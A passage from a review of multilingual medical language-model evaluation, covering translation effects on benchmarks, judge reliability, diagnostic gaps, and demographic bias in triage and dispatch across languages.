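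Expert corrections to the translations moved scores up or down by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, more than in any of the higher-resource languages. Scores rose in some combinations of language and dataset and fell in others, so a benchmark that relies on raw machine translation can overstate or understate a language gap. A distortion of about five points is as large as the average loss in Thai but far too small to explain the loss in Zulu, which was in any case measured on the corrected questions.

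Some of these shifts may be noise. They are measured without their sign, so random ups and downs don't cancel out, and each model answered each item only once, usually at a temperature of 0.7. If 10% of a model's answers to a 75-question dataset switched between right and wrong on a rerun, with equal chances either way, its score would move by about three points on average without any change to the text. The English control's shift of only 0.2 points doesn't rule this out, because that figure is an average in which ups and downs do cancel. The Zulu result looks especially doubtful because Zulu had the largest shift, yet the experts changed only 1.1% of its words, compared with 9.1% in Thai. A single corrected word can decide a medical question, but models that are partly guessing, as several were in Zulu, would also be expected to vary most from run to run.

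Yang and colleagues found a different sign that translation matters. They tested 56 models in 12 languages, with five runs each, and compared every score with the score in the dataset's original language. On datasets first written in English, models scored significantly worse in most other languages, including widely used ones. On datasets first written in Spanish, the gaps among widely used languages were much smaller. Some of English's lead over languages such as French or German may therefore come from using questions first written in English. The Spanish datasets also contain different questions, however, so the original language may not be the only reason for the difference. Nearly every model scored far worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the original language, whether that was English or Spanish.

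### Can a model grade answers in nine languages?

*HealMed*'s open-ended scores are only as reliable as the judge's grading. To check that grading, medical experts scored 45 answers in each of three languages (Thai, Chinese and Japanese) on the same five criteria. In the table, concordance measures agreement on individual answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Language | Experts' average score | Judge's average score | Answers on which they were within one point | Concordance |
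|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

In Japanese, the judge scored answers about three quarters of a point lower than the experts did. One answer, on methods of DNA and RNA sequencing, got 4.6 from the expert and 3.8 from the judge, which marked it down for not comparing specific platforms. The Japanese expert scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which tends to lower concordance even when disagreements are modest.

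This error is larger than the effect the judge is meant to measure. Japanese answers scored on average at most 0.27 points below English ones, but the judge was 0.76 points too harsh in Japanese. If it is equally harsh in English, the errors cancel and the measured gap is about right, but Chen and colleagues did not compare the judge with experts in English, so this is unknown. They also did not check it in Swahili or Zulu, where it reported the largest losses and most of the language problems. The multiple-choice results, which need no judge, show the same ranking, so the drop in Swahili and Zulu is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

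The judge may also give higher scores when the translation is literal. Five open models answered both the machine-translated and the corrected open questions. After the English adjustment, the corrected version scored lower in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, though the average shift in any language was only 0.06 to 0.12 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the judge may more easily match an answer to a question and reference answer that follow the English word for word. The models might also answer better when the wording sounds translated. The 18 cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because all eight languages in a dataset share one English adjustment, so a chance rise in the English score would make all eight shifts look more negative.

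GPT-4o, an older judge, was also uneven across languages. For *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used it to decide whether answers in two languages agreed, and compared its verdicts with those of native speakers on their team. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.71 for Chinese, 0.66 for Turkish and 0.50 for German. German had the lowest kappa even though it is the closest of the three to English, so a judge's reliability has to be checked in each language.

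### Diagnosis in widely used languages

A much larger study found hardly any language gap in diagnosis. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, used 4,917 published cases covering 360 genetic diseases. They reduced each case to standard terms for signs and symptoms, then put translations of those terms into sentence templates with the patient's age and sex. This produced matching prompts in English, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish.

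The August 2024 version of GPT-4o put the correct disease first in 19.9% of the English cases and in 16.9% to 20.6% of cases in the other languages. It was slightly more accurate in Dutch and Turkish than in English. The differences were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so many cases, but most were small. Accuracy was lowest in Japanese, at 16.9%. These percentages leave out replies that contained no diagnosis, of which there were 247 in Japanese and one in English. Counting them as failures lowers the Japanese figure to 16.1%.

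These results fit with *HealMed*, where losses in German and Spanish were also small. All ten languages are common on the web, and the study did not test Swahili or Zulu. The test was also easy linguistically. People had already translated or checked the medical terms, and the templates contained no slang or ambiguous phrasing. The models had to give their diagnoses in English so that a program could score them, which meant they needed to understand Turkish, for example, but not write it. In a check on 100 cases, replying in Italian, German or Spanish instead made no consistent difference. The models had probably seen some of the published cases in training, which could raise the scores and perhaps mask a language gap.

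*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of six models in English and Polish. The 30 cases came from real patients, and the researchers never published the texts, to keep them out of training data. For each case, a model proposed three diagnoses. Each diagnosis could earn one point for plausibility and up to two points each for the evidence in favour, the evidence against and the choice of further tests. Points for the final diagnosis and the decision on hospital admission brought the maximum to 24. Two physicians scored every answer, and a third settled large disagreements.

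| Model | English lead over Polish (out of 24 points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.02 | −2.06 to 2.03 |
| Bielik | 0.35 | −1.70 to 2.40 |
| OpenBioLLM | 2.78 | 0.74 to 4.83 |
| Meditron3 | 4.57 | 2.52 to 6.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.97 | 2.92 to 7.01 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.73 | 4.69 to 8.78 |

With 30 cases, the study could have missed a gap of about two points between languages for GPT-5. Bielik, a model built for Polish, had no detectable gap either, but it scored about 11 points in each language, compared with about 19 for GPT-5. A clinic that chose a model only for its small language gap could end up with one that performs poorly in both languages.

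Two of these models were also tested in the studies above, with quite different results. Qwen2.5-72B lost over a quarter of the available points in Polish, but in *HealMed* it lost only about two percentage points in German and Spanish. Meditron3 scored 4.57 points higher in English than in Polish, yet on the rare-disease cases it placed the right answer in its top ten less often in English than in any other language (23.2%, against 28.0% in Dutch). Polish might be harder for these models than the other languages, but the task probably matters too. In the Polish study, the differences were clearest in the list of possible diagnoses, the reasons given and the tests proposed, and less clear in the final diagnosis. A test that scores only the final answer would miss much of this, even though such differences could lead to a patient having an unnecessary scan or missing a necessary one.

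### Real records and worried patients

Doctors' notes are full of abbreviations, typing errors and half-sentences that exam questions don't have. For *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 87 tasks in nine languages from health records, case reports and online consultations, and tested 95 models on them. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 92 on US medical licensing questions but averaged 44.2 out of 100 on BRIDGE. The best score was 44.8 without examples and 55.5 with five worked examples in the prompt. The public ranking has since grown to 107 models, according to Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*.

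The scores show that real clinical text is hard, but most of them can't show a language gap because the tasks differ between languages. English has 35 tasks and Norwegian has three, and a model could do better in Norwegian just because those three are easier. The only matching pair of tasks is a set of two-statement items in English and its full Russian translation, and every model did better in English. *HealMed*'s warning about translated questions also applies to the Russian items.

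Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, wrote 60 messages from imaginary patients worried about pain, looks, cost and treatment time, and sent each one in English and Turkish to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three orthodontists in Turkey, who did not know which model had written which reply, scored the replies for empathy, accuracy, comprehensiveness, personalisation, safety and respect for the patient's own decisions. English replies averaged 3.92 out of 5 and Turkish replies 3.51, and English replies scored higher on all six criteria.

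Those averages leave out 48 of Gemini's 60 Turkish replies, which broke off before the end. Ozcan and Allaf suspect that Turkish needs more tokens, so the replies hit the 2,000-token limit, but their program did not record why each reply stopped. Leaving these replies out makes the Turkish answers look better than a patient would find them. But the English average includes all 60 of Gemini's replies, which had the highest scores and so raised that average. Claude and GPT-4o averaged about 3.85 in English, still well above the Turkish average, so Gemini probably explains only a small part of the gap.

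Longer replies also got higher scores, and GPT-4o's Turkish replies averaged 190 words, compared with 288 in English. The gap in scores remained after adjusting for word count, but that adjustment is rough because Turkish often expresses in one word what takes several in English. All three orthodontists had trained in Turkish, so they may have noticed awkward phrasing more readily in that language.

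### When a different answer is correct

Most of these tests assume that a question has the same right answer in every language. Schlicht and colleagues instead checked whether a model's answers in German, Turkish and Chinese agreed with its English answer, without judging which was right. They used 426 health questions and four models from 2024. GPT-4o split each answer into parts, such as the direct reply, the evidence behind it and the advice for individual patients, and compared the parts across languages.

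The direct replies disagreed with the English ones in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language. For advice about individual circumstances, the range was 60% to 86%. The researchers counted an empty part of an answer as a disagreement, and Turkish answers often left out the guidelines or the advice to see a professional. A shorter answer isn't necessarily wrong, though leaving out the advice to see a doctor could matter a lot. Dates and quantities also often changed with the language, which is harder to excuse because they can't all be right. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, which the study didn't measure, even though the models ran at temperature zero.

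Sometimes the answer should change with the language, because guidelines and available drugs differ between countries. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) give the example of osteoporosis in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. American guidelines combine bone density with a fracture-risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, age and sex. Two doctors could therefore follow their own country's guidelines correctly and treat the same woman differently. Doctors in Germany and Spain also prescribe the painkiller metamizole, which is not approved in the United States.

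A test that ignores local context can penalise good advice. Bui and colleagues describe a study by Dey and colleagues (2025) of a chatbot that answers Indian women's questions about sexual and reproductive health. The study used a scoring guide from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Dietary advice suited to India lost marks because it did not match a list of fish sold in the United States, and breastfeeding advice was rejected because it left out US federal law.

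Professionals disagree about whether a model's medical answers should vary with language. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether answers should stay the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with each language. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States wanted answers to stay the same. At least three quarters of the anthropologists in each country wanted them to adapt. The survey did not include patients as a group, and respondents had to choose one rule for all cases, although a doctor could sensibly want the same overdose warning in every language but different advice on when to start cancer screening.

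Language is also a poor guide to which guidelines apply. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires, or from Boston, where the patient needs American guidelines explained in Spanish. In Wong's headache test, Gemini's advice changed with the language in a way that suggests it was inferring the country from it. A system that asked where the patient is would be safer. Testers could name a country in every prompt and mark the answer by that country's guidelines, while using the same correct answer for every country on questions such as how a drug works. According to Bui and colleagues, no existing benchmark separates these two kinds of question.

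### Translating into English first

If a model does best in English, one remedy is to translate the patient's question into English and translate the model's answer back. Results from *HealMed* allow a rough estimate of when this would help, assuming that the model always gets badly translated questions wrong and answers the rest as well as it does in English. Translation would help GPT-5.4 in Zulu only if it spoiled fewer than about 7% of the questions. It would help Qwen2.5-72B even if it spoiled 60% of them, because that model does so poorly in Zulu. The estimate covers only multiple-choice questions, and translating written answers back into Zulu could introduce further errors.

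So translation is most useful for weaker models, such as those a clinic runs on its own computers to save money or protect privacy. A clinic that can send its questions to a strong commercial model for translation could usually use that model to answer them directly.

In an earlier study, *Multi-OphthaLingua* (2025), Restrepo, Wu and colleagues tested six models on equivalent questions about eye disease in seven languages. Eye specialists wrote the questions in their own languages, according to Bui and colleagues, which avoids some of the problems of translated exams. Having the model translate the question into English and reason from there did not by itself close the performance gap between languages. Neither did giving it relevant documents to consult, and such methods often failed to help in every language. Combining documents with a step in which the model checked its own answer raised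 performance in all seven languages and narrowed the gap.

Some models switch to English without being told to. Chen and colleagues looked at 15 answers each in Thai, Chinese and Japanese from HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model that often shows its reasoning. The reasoning was mainly in English in all seven Thai answers that showed it, and in Chinese in all 15 Chinese answers. The sample is too small to show whether the switch helps or hurts.

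Translation also removes a clue about where the patient lives. A patient in Tokyo could then get advice meant for someone in the United States, as Wong's translated Japanese prompts showed. Stating the country in the translated question should help.

Another remedy is to train models on the languages they handle badly. Yang and colleagues did this with small models, using GlobMed's translations into 12 languages. The average accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 43.8% to 62.2%, and that of MedGemma-4B from 42.0% to 57.3%, with especially large gains in languages such as Swahili and Zulu. Small models that a clinic can afford to run could improve a lot with this training. However, the training and test questions came from the same collection and were translated by the same process, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the questions' format and style. Yang and colleagues have not yet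 tested the trained models on open questions, where the model has to write its own answer in Swahili or Zulu.

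## Whether bias between patient groups changes with language

A model that answers badly in Swahili may answer just as badly for men as for women. Lower accuracy can also narrow the gap between groups. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly for one patient group and 76% for another in English. In a second language, it misreads a quarter of each group's questions and gets those wrong. Its accuracy falls to 60% and 57%, so the gap narrows from four points to three even though both groups get worse answers. The gap could also widen if the patient's sex or race influences the model more when it understands less of the case. A drop in overall accuracy doesn't show which has happened. In *HealMed*, problems with demographic applicability stayed below 3%, even though accuracy in Zulu fell sharply.

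To find out whether bias changes with language, testers need to measure how much the gap between patient groups differs from one language to another. This takes many more answers than measuring the gap in one language. If a model is right about 80% of the time and every comparison uses different patients, a tester needs roughly 1,000 patients in each group, or 2,000 answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in one language. Detecting a five-point difference in gaps between two languages takes about 2,000 patients per group in each language, or 8,000 answers. Using matched cases, which appear in every version and every language, reduces these numbers.

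### CLINIC's fairness tasks

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages on 18 tasks, three of which concern fairness. Its questions are based on health information that the US National Library of Medicine publishes in English and in professional translations, and on drug documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. GPT-4o wrote each question from the English text, then wrote the version in the other language using both texts.

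The results are averages for three tiers of languages. The high tier consists of Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. The mid tier consists of Bengali, Russian and Vietnamese, and the low tier consists of Hausa, Nepali, Somali and Swahili. Bilingual reviewers rated small samples of the translated questions from 1 to 5, and the average ratings ranged from 3.1 for Bengali to 4.65 for Arabic. Some differences between languages may therefore come from the quality of the translated questions.

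In the gender stereotype test, the model fills in a blank in a sentence, such as one about a chief neurosurgeon who leads an operation and mentors residents. GPT-4o judges the answers, and the score is the share of blanks filled with a gender-neutral word such as "they".

| Model | High tier | Mid tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 83.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.6% | 69.3% | 40.3% |
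| GPT-4o mini | 42.3% | 59.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.8% | 52.7% | 21.5% |
| OpenBioLLM (medical) | 32.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |

Twelve of the 13 models scored lowest in the low tier, but seven scored highest in the mid tier, which is unexpected if neutrality depends on how much text in a language a model was trained on.

Grammar could explain part of this pattern. Bengali uses the same pronouns for men and women, so any pronoun a model puts in the blank is neutral. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% in Bengali for that reason and matched its high-tier average of 56.5% in Russian and Vietnamese. Its mid-tier average would then be 71%, which would account for about half of the 27-point rise.

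The low tier doesn't fit this explanation. Swahili has no gendered pronouns either, so it should raise the average. Yet GPT-4o mini averaged only 16.3% across the four languages, so it scored at most about 65% in Swahili, even if it scored zero in the other three. Perhaps the model filled some blanks with gendered nouns or English pronouns, or the judge took the Swahili *yeye*, which means "he" or "she", for "he".

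Grammar can also force a gendered or neutral answer. A French sentence about *le chirurgien* (the surgeon, masculine) calls for *il* (he), whatever the model associates with surgeons. In Spanish, *su* means "his", "her" or "their", so a blank for a possessive gets a neutral word. An average over eight languages that differ this much is a poor measure of stereotypes in any one of them.

Even in English, the neutrality rate is a weak measure of stereotyping. A model that always wrote "he" for surgeons and "she" for nurses would score zero, but a model that wrote "he" and "she" equally often for both jobs would too. Comparing how often a model writes "she" for each job within one language would tell the two apart.

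The disparagement questions ask the model to choose between two patients on non-medical grounds, for example whether the last ventilator should go to the rich patient or the poor one. The score is the share of questions the model refuses to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 66.7% in the high tier, 67.3% in the mid tier and 62.0% in the low tier. Twelve of the 13 models refused less often in the low tier than in the high tier, by 1.5 to 14.7 percentage points.

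Declining to pick the rich patient over the poor one is sensible, so the drop in refusals is a bad sign. But a refusal rate doesn't show whom a model favours when it does answer. Two models that each refuse 60% of the questions would get the same score, even if one gave every remaining ventilator to the rich patient and the other split them evenly. A triage system also has to rank patients, so it can't refuse. Fairness there means giving the same urgency to two people with the same symptoms, which a counterfactual test measures directly.

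Refusal rates can also change for reasons unrelated to fairness. *CLINIC* includes jailbreak questions, which try to trick a model into giving unsafe advice. Qwen2-1.5B, a very small model, resisted them 45.2% of the time in the high tier and 70.4% in the low tier. A model this small is unlikely to be safer in Somali than in English, so it probably often failed to produce any usable advice, which the judge counted as safe.

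**Preference by nationality.** Here the blank replaces a nationality, and the model suggests one. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues measured how lopsided the suggestions were with a statistic called skewness,

skewness = *m*₃ / *m*₂^(3/2),

where *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the averages of the squared and cubed distances from the mean. Higher values are meant to show a stronger preference for particular nationalities. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest skewness in all three tiers. Three medical models had the highest, particularly in the low tier.

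The calculation presumably uses how often each nationality appears, since nationalities aren't numbers. If so, skewness can't measure how strong a preference is. Suppose a model fills 50 blanks from a list of ten nationalities. The skewness is 2.67 whether it writes "American" every time or writes "American" 14 times and each of the others four times, because the formula cancels out the size of the imbalance. The language of the text also matters, because "Somali" is a reasonable guess in a Somali text. A model that always made that guess would look very biased without having treated any patient worse.

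Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues conclude that models perform much worse in lower-resource languages, including on fairness. Most of the models they tested do use fewer neutral words and refuse less often in those languages. But none of the three tasks compares the care that two patients would get, so the results don't show a gap between patient groups that could be compared across languages.

### The same emergency calls in English and Mandarin

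No published study appears to run the same medical cases in several languages while changing only the patient's race or sex. The closest experiment is *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026). Guey, Zhang and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of emergency calls and asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to give each call a priority from 1 (no police needed) to 5 (immediate specialised response).

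Five pairs varied gender, with a woman in one version and a man in the other. In another five, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and didn't state the suspect's race in the other. In the last five, a person had Islamic dress or a Muslim name in only one version. A certified interpreter wrote the Mandarin versions and replaced American streets and institutions with Chinese ones. Each model rated each version 30 times in each language, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

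For each model and pair, the researchers subtracted one version's average priority from the other's. They then averaged the absolute differences.

| Patient or suspect attribute | Average gap in English | Average gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The gender gap was roughly twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the race gap was half as large. These changes cancel out in the overall averages, so a single bias score per language would have shown almost no difference. Testing in English alone would have found only about half the gender gap seen in Mandarin.

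The signed gaps for individual calls are more informative. A positive gap means higher priority for the woman or for the call about a Black suspect.

| Call | English | Mandarin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger follows a woman home, compared with a man | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.10 |
| Neighbour has bruises, woman compared with man | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| Black man follows the caller home, compared with race unstated | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
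| Drunk Black man outside a bar, compared with race unstated | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.05 |

The models gave more priority to female victims in both languages, and this tendency was stronger in Mandarin. Mentioning that the man who followed the caller was Black lowered the priority, the opposite of what a simple stereotype would predict. That effect was significant in English (p = 0.001) but not in Mandarin (p = 0.075). These separate p-values are weak evidence that the two languages differ, because the proper test is on the change in the effect between languages, and a change of 0.11 could be partly chance.

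The study also used few calls. When a call described violence in progress, nearly every model gave it the same priority in every version, and the average gap was 0.015. All the large gaps came from unclear situations such as loitering or an abandoned bag, where the average was 0.207. Only three calls for each attribute were therefore informative, however many times the models rated them. Guey and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, but they did not measure a noise floor, and they averaged the gaps without their direction, which makes any noise look like bias.

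We can't assume that these gaps would have the same size or direction in medicine. The race cue described a suspect, not a patient, and a model may associate a Black man with being a foreigner more strongly in a Chinese city than in an American one. The test also moved the calls to China, so the setting changed along with the language. The test design still applies to medicine, as does the warning that gender and race gaps can move in opposite directions. Bias is probably concentrated in unclear cases in medicine too. If so, a medical test should include many patients on the border between two urgency levels, because any model could look fair in any language if it were tested only on obvious heart attacks.

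### Sex-swapped triage records in French and English

*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found something similar about borderline patients. The researchers trained a model to imitate the urgency levels that nurses in Bordeaux had assigned. They used a second model to rewrite each record with the patient's sex reversed, then compared the predictions for the two versions. They repeated this with American records from the MIMIC-IV dataset. In both countries, the sex gap was negligible for the most critical patients and largest at the middle level of urgency.

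Overall, the female version was more likely than the male one to get a less urgent triage level, by 1.1 percentage points in the French data (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3) and 2.2 in the American data (1.7 to 2.7). The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but it may have nothing to do with language, because the hospitals, nurses, patients and triage scales also differ.

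Which country looks more biased depends on the measure. Reversing the patient's sex changed far more of the American model's predictions (28.2%) than the French model's (8.4%). But among the changed pairs, the woman received the less urgent level slightly more often in France (about 56% of the time) than in the United States (about 54%). Both effects average only one or two hundredths of an urgency level per patient, and they describe patterns in hospital records, not the behaviour of a chatbot that a patient might use.

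The study also shows why swapping a patient's sex in a note is harder in some languages. Ghosh and colleagues built their English pronoun test, MEDEQUALQA, by changing a few short words. In French, articles, adjectives and participles have to change as well. The original and swapped notes had an average similarity of 0.9996 in English and 0.969 in French, where 1 means identical.

A translation that misses gendered word endings could distort the result by making a patient's record contradict itself. In one experiment, Guerra-Adames and colleagues reversed the sex in the French text but left the separate field for sex unchanged. Predictions moved towards greater urgency, by a net 10.3 points when the text changed from male to female and 12.3 points when it changed from female to male. Because both changes moved predictions in the same direction, a preference for one sex can't explain the shift.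 The model was probably reacting to the contradiction between the text and the field.

### Depression in English and Chinese

One small health study does report a gap between groups that differs by language, although the groups are nationalities instead of races or sexes. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who has no energy and finds it hard to concentrate. The prompt was in English or Chinese, and it set the conversation among people from China or the United States. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. Each combination of language and nationality ran 100 times per model.

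English prompts drew more severe assessments from both models. GPT-4o's average depression rating was 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese, a difference too small to matter much. DeepSeek's was 62.9 in English and exactly 40 on every run in Chinese. The gap in recommending a therapist was larger for GPT-4o (81.2 in English, 72.3 in Chinese), and it did not depend significantly on the country. For DeepSeek it did. Its four averages follow from the published figures:

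| DeepSeek-V3: likelihood of recommending a therapist | American setting | Chinese setting | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 72.9 | 67.1 | 5.8 |
| Chinese prompt | 56.2 | 36.0 | 20.2 |
| **Language gap** | 16.7 | 31.1 | **Difference in gaps: 14.4** |

DeepSeek's gap between the two nationalities was six points in English and more than three times as large in Chinese, so someone who tested it only in English might have called the gap minor. Unlike the basic prompts in Wong's headache test, this prompt stated the country, and the language still changed the advice.

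These ratings don't clearly measure bias in care. The prompt told the models to answer as people with that background would, so the lower ratings in Chinese may accurately imitate attitudes to therapy. Jia, Lam and Wang cite an experiment in which bilingual people were more positive about mental health care when they read the scenario in English than in Chinese. The right answer is also unclear, because tiredness and poor concentration alone don't establish depression. All 800 replies concern one message, so we can't tell whether another symptom would give the same pattern.

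Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, though mainly in English. They had 10 models sort words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" between pairs of groups, such as white and African American patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean stereotyped sorting, the average score for race was 0.61. A preliminary check with Chinese prompts found highly correlated bias patterns. This suggests that the same associations appear in both languages, but it doesn't show that they are equally strong, because the correlation would be perfect even if every Chinese score were half its English value.

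### Results from outside medicine

General studies of bias across languages disagree, partly because they measure different things. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to approve or reject 70 requests for things such as loans, visas and refunds. They tested the requests in English and Dutch, varying the applicant's age, gender and background. The patterns were largely consistent. When the text stated these details outright, both models tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans in both languages.

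GPT-4o's approval rates varied more between patient backgrounds in Dutch than in English. Across all 70 requests, the gap between the most and least favoured backgrounds was 2.6 points in English and 3.7 in Dutch. Among requests without a near-certain answer, the gap was 10.2 points in English and 19.5 in Dutch, but those figures come from partly different sets of requests, 18 in English and 10 in Dutch. The difference of about one point across all 70 requests is therefore the fairer estimate.

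Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4's answers showed more stereotyping overall in Arabic and Spanish than in English and Chinese. They machine-translated 100 questions on each of five attributes into Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish. Some of the questions can't be answered from the text, so the correct reply is that one can't tell.

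Their score for the unanswerable questions mixes bias with accuracy:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × lean,

where the lean runs from −1 to 1 and shows how far the model's definite answers follow a stereotype. With a lean of 0.5 in both languages, a model with 90% accuracy in English and 60% in Arabic would score 0.05 and 0.20. The higher score does describe a real problem, because Arabic speakers would get more stereotyped answers. But it comes entirely from the language gap, and a developer would fix it by improving the model's Arabic. Reporting the lean separately would show whether the stereotype itself had grown.

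### Which groups to compare in which country

Comparing bias across languages assumes that a patient attribute means the same thing in each language, but American race categories often don't. The pain test by Young and Matthews covers four races familiar from American medical records. If the test were translated literally into Spanish for use in Mexico, "Hispanic" would describe almost every patient. "A Black woman" in a Japanese case may suggest a visitor from abroad, with different insurance and perhaps an interpreter. A model that then changes its advice may be responding to those circumstances.

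An ethnicity label may also look out of place in some records. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PAINT*, extracted demographic details from medical texts in four languages. Ethnicity appeared in 89.6% of the American intensive care records, 73.8% of the Brazilian hospital records, 1.9% of the Spanish cancer reports and none of the Japanese medication incident reports. These documents serve different purposes, so the figures don't show how often doctors in each country record ethnicity, and clinicians did not check the extracted ethnicity data. Still, a Spanish cancer report that opens with the patient's race would be unlike most of those in the set, and this might affect a model's output.

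*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three Chinese models using local patient categories. The models received 19 clinical cases in 32 versions each, which varied the patient's sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education, income and health insurance. In 11 of the 19 cases, at least one of these attributes significantly changed how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred. Sex did so in eight cases and ethnicity in seven, but neither sex and neither ethnic group was consistently at a disadvantage.

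The models were more likely to refer minority, uninsured and low-income patients to another hospital. Liu and colleagues see this as a possible refusal to treat them, though a referral can also get a patient to a better-equipped hospital. "Minority" is also a coarse label, since it covers 55 officially recognised groups. The researchers didn't run the cases in English, so the study shows gaps between patient groups for China but not whether those gaps change with language.

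The patient attributes a bias test should include depend on the country. Huijzer and Chen included Turkish and Moroccan backgrounds because these are large minorities in the Netherlands. A test for India would probably need caste and religion. In Germany or the Gulf states, migration status may matter more than race because it can determine what care a person is entitled to. Religion is worth testing in many countries because it produced the largest gaps in the dispatch experiment. Local research on which patients get worse care from human doctors is a sensible starting point for choosing attributes.

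Choosing the cues also requires local knowledge. An Indian surname can signal caste, religion and region, so a tester who changes it may alter all three. Using several names per group would help, as it did in the English pain test.

Local categories make comparisons between countries harder. The United States has no equivalent of China's gap between Han and minority patients, so subtracting one country's gap from the other's would mean little. Sex and age are easier to match. For a local attribute such as caste, testers can keep the country fixed and change only the language. They could describe the same Indian patients in Hindi and in English, both of which a doctor in Delhi might use. A difference between the Hindi and English gaps would then reflect language more than country.

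### Pain cases that could support such a test

Much of the raw material for a multilingual test of medical AI already exists. Zhang and colleagues built *PAINT* from 2,963 medical exam questions and 17,795 clinical records in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. Three open models labelled whether each text mentions pain, whether the patient has pain, where the pain is and what it feels like. They also labelled the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. For the two yes-or-no pain labels, the researchers kept only texts on which all three models agreed.

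Ten clinicians checked samples in all four languages. On the clinical records, the labels for age, gender and occupation were right 92% to 100% of the time. The pain labels agreed with the clinicians at a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect.

A tester could take the cases with pain, reverse the patient's sex and ask a model for a pain score and a painkiller, as Young and Matthews did in English. The exam questions alone include 609 in which the models agreed that the patient has pain, about 12 times as many as the 50 cases in Q-Pain. Not all would be usable, because many aren't about pain treatment, and the Spanish and Japanese exams state a gender in fewer than half of their questions.

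The tester would also have to translate every case into all four languages, because the exams in *PAINT* come from different countries and don't share questions. Otherwise, a larger sex gap in the Japanese set could simply mean that its cases are harder or less clear-cut. Pain vocabulary makes translation difficult. English, Spanish and Portuguese describe pain with separate adjectives such as "sharp" or *punzante*, while Japanese often combines the pain and its location in a single word, such as *zutsū* (headache).

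None of the texts includes a numerical pain score. Licences prevent Zhang and colleagues from sharing the clinical records, but researchers with access to the originals can recreate the labels. Zhang and colleagues present fairness auditing as one intended use of *PAINT* but have not yet run a bias test with it.

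## Dialect, patients' own wording and speech

Two people with the same symptom might write to a clinic. One reports "chest tightness on exertion since Tuesday", and the other writes "my chest been getting tight since tuesday when i go up the stairs". Neither mentions race, age or schooling, but "been getting" is common in African American English, and the missing capitals suggest casual typing. A model trained on large amounts of text may have learned to associate such features with particular groups of people.

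A test that swaps "Black" for "white" can't detect this, because the rest of the wording, usually a doctor's, is the same in both versions of the case. A model could ignore the label and still answer the two messages above differently. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) makes this criticism of attribute swaps. It also cites a study from outside medicine by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in which models tended to choose harsher sentences for defendants when their tweets were in African American English than when they were in standard American English.

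### Real users, identical questions

Kearney and colleagues started with 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. After each conversation they added a yes-or-no question about whether a symptom needs medical attention. A doctor had checked that the right answer to each of the 102 questions didn't depend on who was asking. The researchers read the probability of "yes" directly from two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, so random variation between runs couldn't affect the result.

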